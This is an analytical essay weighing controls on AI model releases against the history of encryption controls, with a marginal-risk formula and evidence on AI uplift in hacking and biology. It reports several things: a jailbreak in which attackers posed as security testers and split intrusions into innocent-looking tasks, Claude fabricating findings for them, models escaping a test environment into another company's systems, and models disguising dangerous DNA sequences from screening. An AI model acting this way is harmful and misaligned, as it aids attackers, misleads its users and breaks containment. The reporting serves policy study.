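The first premise, that AI models could do more harm than encryption, is roughly right. PGP makes a drug dealer's messages harder to read, but it doesn't help him make drugs. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, kept encrypted records, which the police read after finding the key. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having plenty of money and some trained scientists. A good enough AI model might have helped it succeed, which encryption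 could not have done.

Ransomware is the main exception. In 1996 the researchers Adam Young and Moti Yung described how a virus could use public-key cryptography to lock a victim's files until the victim paid. Criminal gangs now do this to hospitals, so encryption can be used to attack people as well as to hide information. But a gang still has to break into the hospital's network first, and AI can help with that too.

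The premise also supports the second one less than it seems to. Secrecy helps with any crime that takes planning, including a very large one, so the worst outcome of strong encryption is the worst plot that a wiretap would have stopped. But people who plan in secret still need the ability to carry out the plan, and an AI model that supplied that ability would increase the number of people who could attempt it.

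### Marginal risk and the value of a control

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing a technology adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds very little if hundreds of videos do the same. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines "uplift" as how much better a non-expert can plan or carry out an attack with a model than with public tools alone.

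The same reasoning gives the value of a control. A control is worth having if

p × (1 − s) × L > C

Here p is how much the control would reduce the yearly chance of disaster if no substitute existed, s is the share of attackers who would find a substitute, L is the loss from the disaster, and C is the control's yearly cost.

Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 0.1 per cent and L is $10 trillion. The control is then worth $10 billion a year if no attacker can find a substitute, and $1 billion a year if 90 per cent of attackers can.

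A pandemic could plausibly cause a loss of $10 trillion. The International Monetary Fund once estimated that Covid-19 would cost $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. For comparison, the White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage. For each size of loss, the table shows the smallest p that would justify a control costing $500 million a year.

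| Attackers who find a substitute | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 99% | Never worth it | 0.5% |
| All | Never worth it | Never worth it |

The third premise is therefore correct only while s is below 1. A larger loss makes it worthwhile to stop a smaller share of attackers, but a control that stops nobody has no benefit, however large the loss. By the late 1990s, export limits on encryption stopped almost nobody who made an effort to get it, because a terrorist could download PGP for free.

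The formula treats all attackers as equally competent, but they aren't. If a control stops only people too incompetent to succeed anyway, it prevents a smaller share of the harm than 1 − s. The share s also changes over time. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, the control in the example above is worth about $5 billion over those six months and almost nothing afterwards.

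Developers use marginal risk to defend their own releases. Reflection, an American company that publishes open-weight models, compared its Beam model with a dozen others before release. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that Beam adds an "immaterial" amount to the biological danger from existing open models. That may well be true, but small increases can add up to a large one. If ten releases in a row each raised the chance of a disaster by a tenth, they would together multiply it by about 2.6, although each developer could truthfully say its own model had changed little.

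### The evidence on hacking

The best-documented misuse of AI so far is an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and disclosed two months later. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

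The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small jobs that looked innocent on their own. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it copied. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of this work. In one sequence the company describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

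Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check everything. Most of the hacking tools were standard free ones. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. They think AI does not yet get attackers into properly maintained systems.

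Later models are much better at hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over all of The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, but it failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. A newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The institute had estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview exceeded that trend.

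AISI can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company, because these simulations had no defenders. An accident in July 2026 gives some idea. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the models obtained passwords, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. They blame OpenAI's poor containment more than the models, which had been told to find ways through a computer system.

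There is therefore strong evidence that AI makes serious hacking easier, but much less evidence about how bad the worst outcome could be. No cyberattack has yet cost nearly as much as a pandemic. An attack that shut down a country's electricity for weeks might, but the published tests don't show that a model could carry one out. For now, hacking belongs nearer the left-hand column of the table, where a control has to reduce the risk by several percentage points to justify its cost.

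### The evidence on biology

The possible harm from biological weapons is clearer than the chance that AI will help to cause it. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and a deliberately chosen virus could be worse.

Models do very well in written biology tests. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. But laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, the manual skill and judgement that people usually learn by practice. A model that answers every question correctly might therefore still be little use to a beginner doing the laboratory work.

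Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to learn the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the Internet and leading AI models with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the Internet alone. The only teaching was safety training and a session on using AI models.

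Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core steps, against five (6.6 per cent) in the Internet group. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the Internet group, but the difference could have been chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on the main result. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

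*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis, challenges the idea that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle. It re-examines the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one step, which involved choosing pieces of DNA and joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the step, so most of the failures seemed to happen at the laboratory bench. However, the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41 per cent (12 out of 29).

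Bad advice from the models explains some of the other failures, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. But the 29 may have been more careful than the other participants, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have raised everyone else to their success rate.

AI helps beginners much more when all the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the Internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that both had attempted. The models often did better still on their own, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the most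 out of them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Gupta and colleagues, who work mostly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested whether an unreleased AI model helped people plan attacks. They had 527 non-experts write plans with or without the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved it. To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the improvement in radiological plans met this standard, and it no longer did in a retest after Amazon added safeguards. The standard is strict, so the result for biological plans doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Amazon was also testing its own product.

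Reflection ran a much smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten K3 users scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's combined score. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But every participant had a model, so the trial couldn't measure how much either one helps beyond an ordinary search engine. Beam came first among 13 models in a written test on human pathogens, with 61 per cent, so the trial is another case in which a model did well on a test but ordinary users did poorly with it.

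*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, reasonably describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed, but the results show a pattern. Models help a lot with problems on a screen, less with a complete plan, and least with physical work. The largest laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on that last obstacle, arguing that the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the reanalysis and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the three sources are not independent.

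### Attackers and defenders

One objection is that AI helps defenders too, as encryption did. Nvidia's open letter relies on this point, and Krikorian adds that openness has consistently favoured defenders because there are more of them and they are better coordinated.

Encryption favours the defender, because a slightly longer key adds almost no work for its user but vastly more for an attacker. AI has no such built-in bias, since the same model can find a software flaw for a programmer to fix or a thief to exploit.

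Software developers still have some advantages over attackers. A company can search its own code for flaws before selling it, and repairing a flaw removes it from every updated copy. Attackers benefit mainly from the delay before customers install the repair. The balance may therefore favour attackers while people are finding old flaws quickly, and shift towards defenders later.

Dario Amodei argues that biology is different. In the July 2026 statement that Anthropic published, he worries that capable models could let people use widely available materials to quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to produce Covid-19 vaccines.

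The history of those vaccines supports him. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December, and most of the world waited longer. AI could shorten the design stage, which was already short. It can do much less to speed up testing a vaccine on thousands of people, manufacturing billions of doses and delivering them.

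Attackers also face practical obstacles, and about 94 per cent of the participants in the 2025 trial failed to complete the core steps. But an attacker needs only one success, while a vaccine has to reach whole populations. Better ventilation, stocks of masks and checks on orders for dangerous DNA don't depend on knowing the virus in advance. Governments could build up these defences before an attack, which would reduce both p and L. Amodei's argument is strongest for a country that has done little to build them up.

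The risk also depends on how many people want to start a pandemic, which no test of an AI model can measure. A virus that spreads around the world would probably reach the attacker's own side, which deters most governments and many terrorists. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, make money from their attacks, so they have a reason to attack every day.

Gomes makes a different objection, that restricting access can move risk instead of reducing it, because people turn to unsupervised suppliers. The espionage campaign partly supports this. Anthropic noticed the attackers because they were using its servers, and over the next ten days it banned their accounts and warned the victims. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have seen anything. This is a good reason not to drive users away from monitored services, but it does little to justify publishing the weights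 of a dangerous model, since that increases unmonitored use.

### What officials predicted about encryption

Officials also predicted disaster from encryption. In July 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh told a Senate committee that strong encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". He expected drug lords, spies and terrorists to communicate without fear of the police.

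Most of this did not happen in the following decade. The federal courts' annual wiretap reports first recorded encryption defeating investigators in 2012, in four cases. By 2017 there were more than a hundred, out of about 3,800 wiretaps. The rate of violent crime in the United States roughly halved between the early 1990s and the early 2010s. Two days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for guaranteed government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks.

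Officials sometimes exaggerated too. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 locked phones and other devices in 2017. In 2018 it admitted that it had counted some more than once, and the true number was reportedly between 1,000 and 2,000.

The record doesn't show that encryption was harmless. Crime fell for other reasons, and the wiretap figures leave out cases where police didn't apply for an order because they expected to hear nothing useful. Encrypted services have also protected people who share images of child abuse. But over the same period police gained new sources of evidence that Freeh did not allow for in his prediction, such as location records from mobile phones. The National Academies judged in 1996 that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and their forecast has proved much more accurate than Freeh's.

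His mistake is a reason to ask officials who predict disaster from AI for their evidence, especially when they keep it secret, as they did in the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak. It gives us little reason to think they are right or wrong this time. Nobody in 1997 could run an experiment to measure how much encryption would damage police work ten years later, but researchers have begun to test whether AI models break into simulated networks or help beginners grow cells. Some results, such as the main one from the laboratory trial, were less alarming than the models' test scores had suggested.

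### Probabilities that nobody can check

The formula can also justify almost any control, because an official who wants one can pick numbers that support it. If a disaster would cause a loss of $10 trillion, a control that lowers its yearly probability by only one in a million is worth $10 million a year. The disaster hasn't happened, so nobody can tell from experience whether the true reduction is one in a million, one in a thousand or zero.

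A government that refuses to estimate the probability of a disaster and does nothing is still acting as if that probability were very small. A fairer rule is to count unlikely benefits as well as unlikely disasters. If a limit on biology models has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster and the same chance of blocking a discovery that would have stopped an equally bad disaster, the two cancel out. Supporters of controls often leave out the chance of blocking such a discovery.

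Experts can also make forecasts that depend on the results of experiments. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts of this kind, based on the laboratory trial. The forecasters expected that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. The 2025 trial suggested that the models of the time were unlikely to have so large an effect. After the forecasters saw its results and each other's predictions, their estimates moved closer together.

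These probabilities are still guesses, even when people agree on them, but officials can use them to know in advance which result should change their minds. The formula is also more reliable for choosing between controls than for setting total spending. If two controls address the same disaster, L is the same for both, so officials only have to judge which one removes more risk for its cost.

### Controls that the argument supports

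If the argument succeeds, it succeeds mainly for biology, where the loss could be enormous and defence is slow. The argument supports testing the most capable models for biological dangers before anyone publishes their weights, and leaving some knowledge of dangerous viruses out of open-weight models.

The argument supports controls outside AI just as well. Anyone who wants to make a virus from its sequence needs the DNA, and companies that make DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. AI may weaken this screening too. Reflection tested whether models could disguise such sequences from screening software, and Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46 per cent. Other AI models graded the attempts and nobody ordered any DNA, so the result is only tentative evidence of a risk. Still, better screening would apply to every attacker who has to buy DNA, whichever model they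 used.

For hacking, the argument supports less burdensome and more temporary measures, such as giving defenders a new model first and watching for misuse on hosted services. It gives little support to an order like the one in June 2026, which cut off a great many harmless users even though other models could find the same flaws. It also doesn't support banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because a ban would remove almost none of the risk.

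Blocking a model's release achieves little once a comparable model is free to download, so testing matters most for the first model with a new dangerous ability. If a Chinese developer builds that model, an American law can't delay its release.

Even when controls successfully delay access to a model, the delay may get shorter. Some developers of specialised biology models describe their methods but withhold the weights or data, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can reproduce such models from the limited information available. An attacker with an agent that can do this has a substitute for the original model, even if nobody leaks or publishes it.
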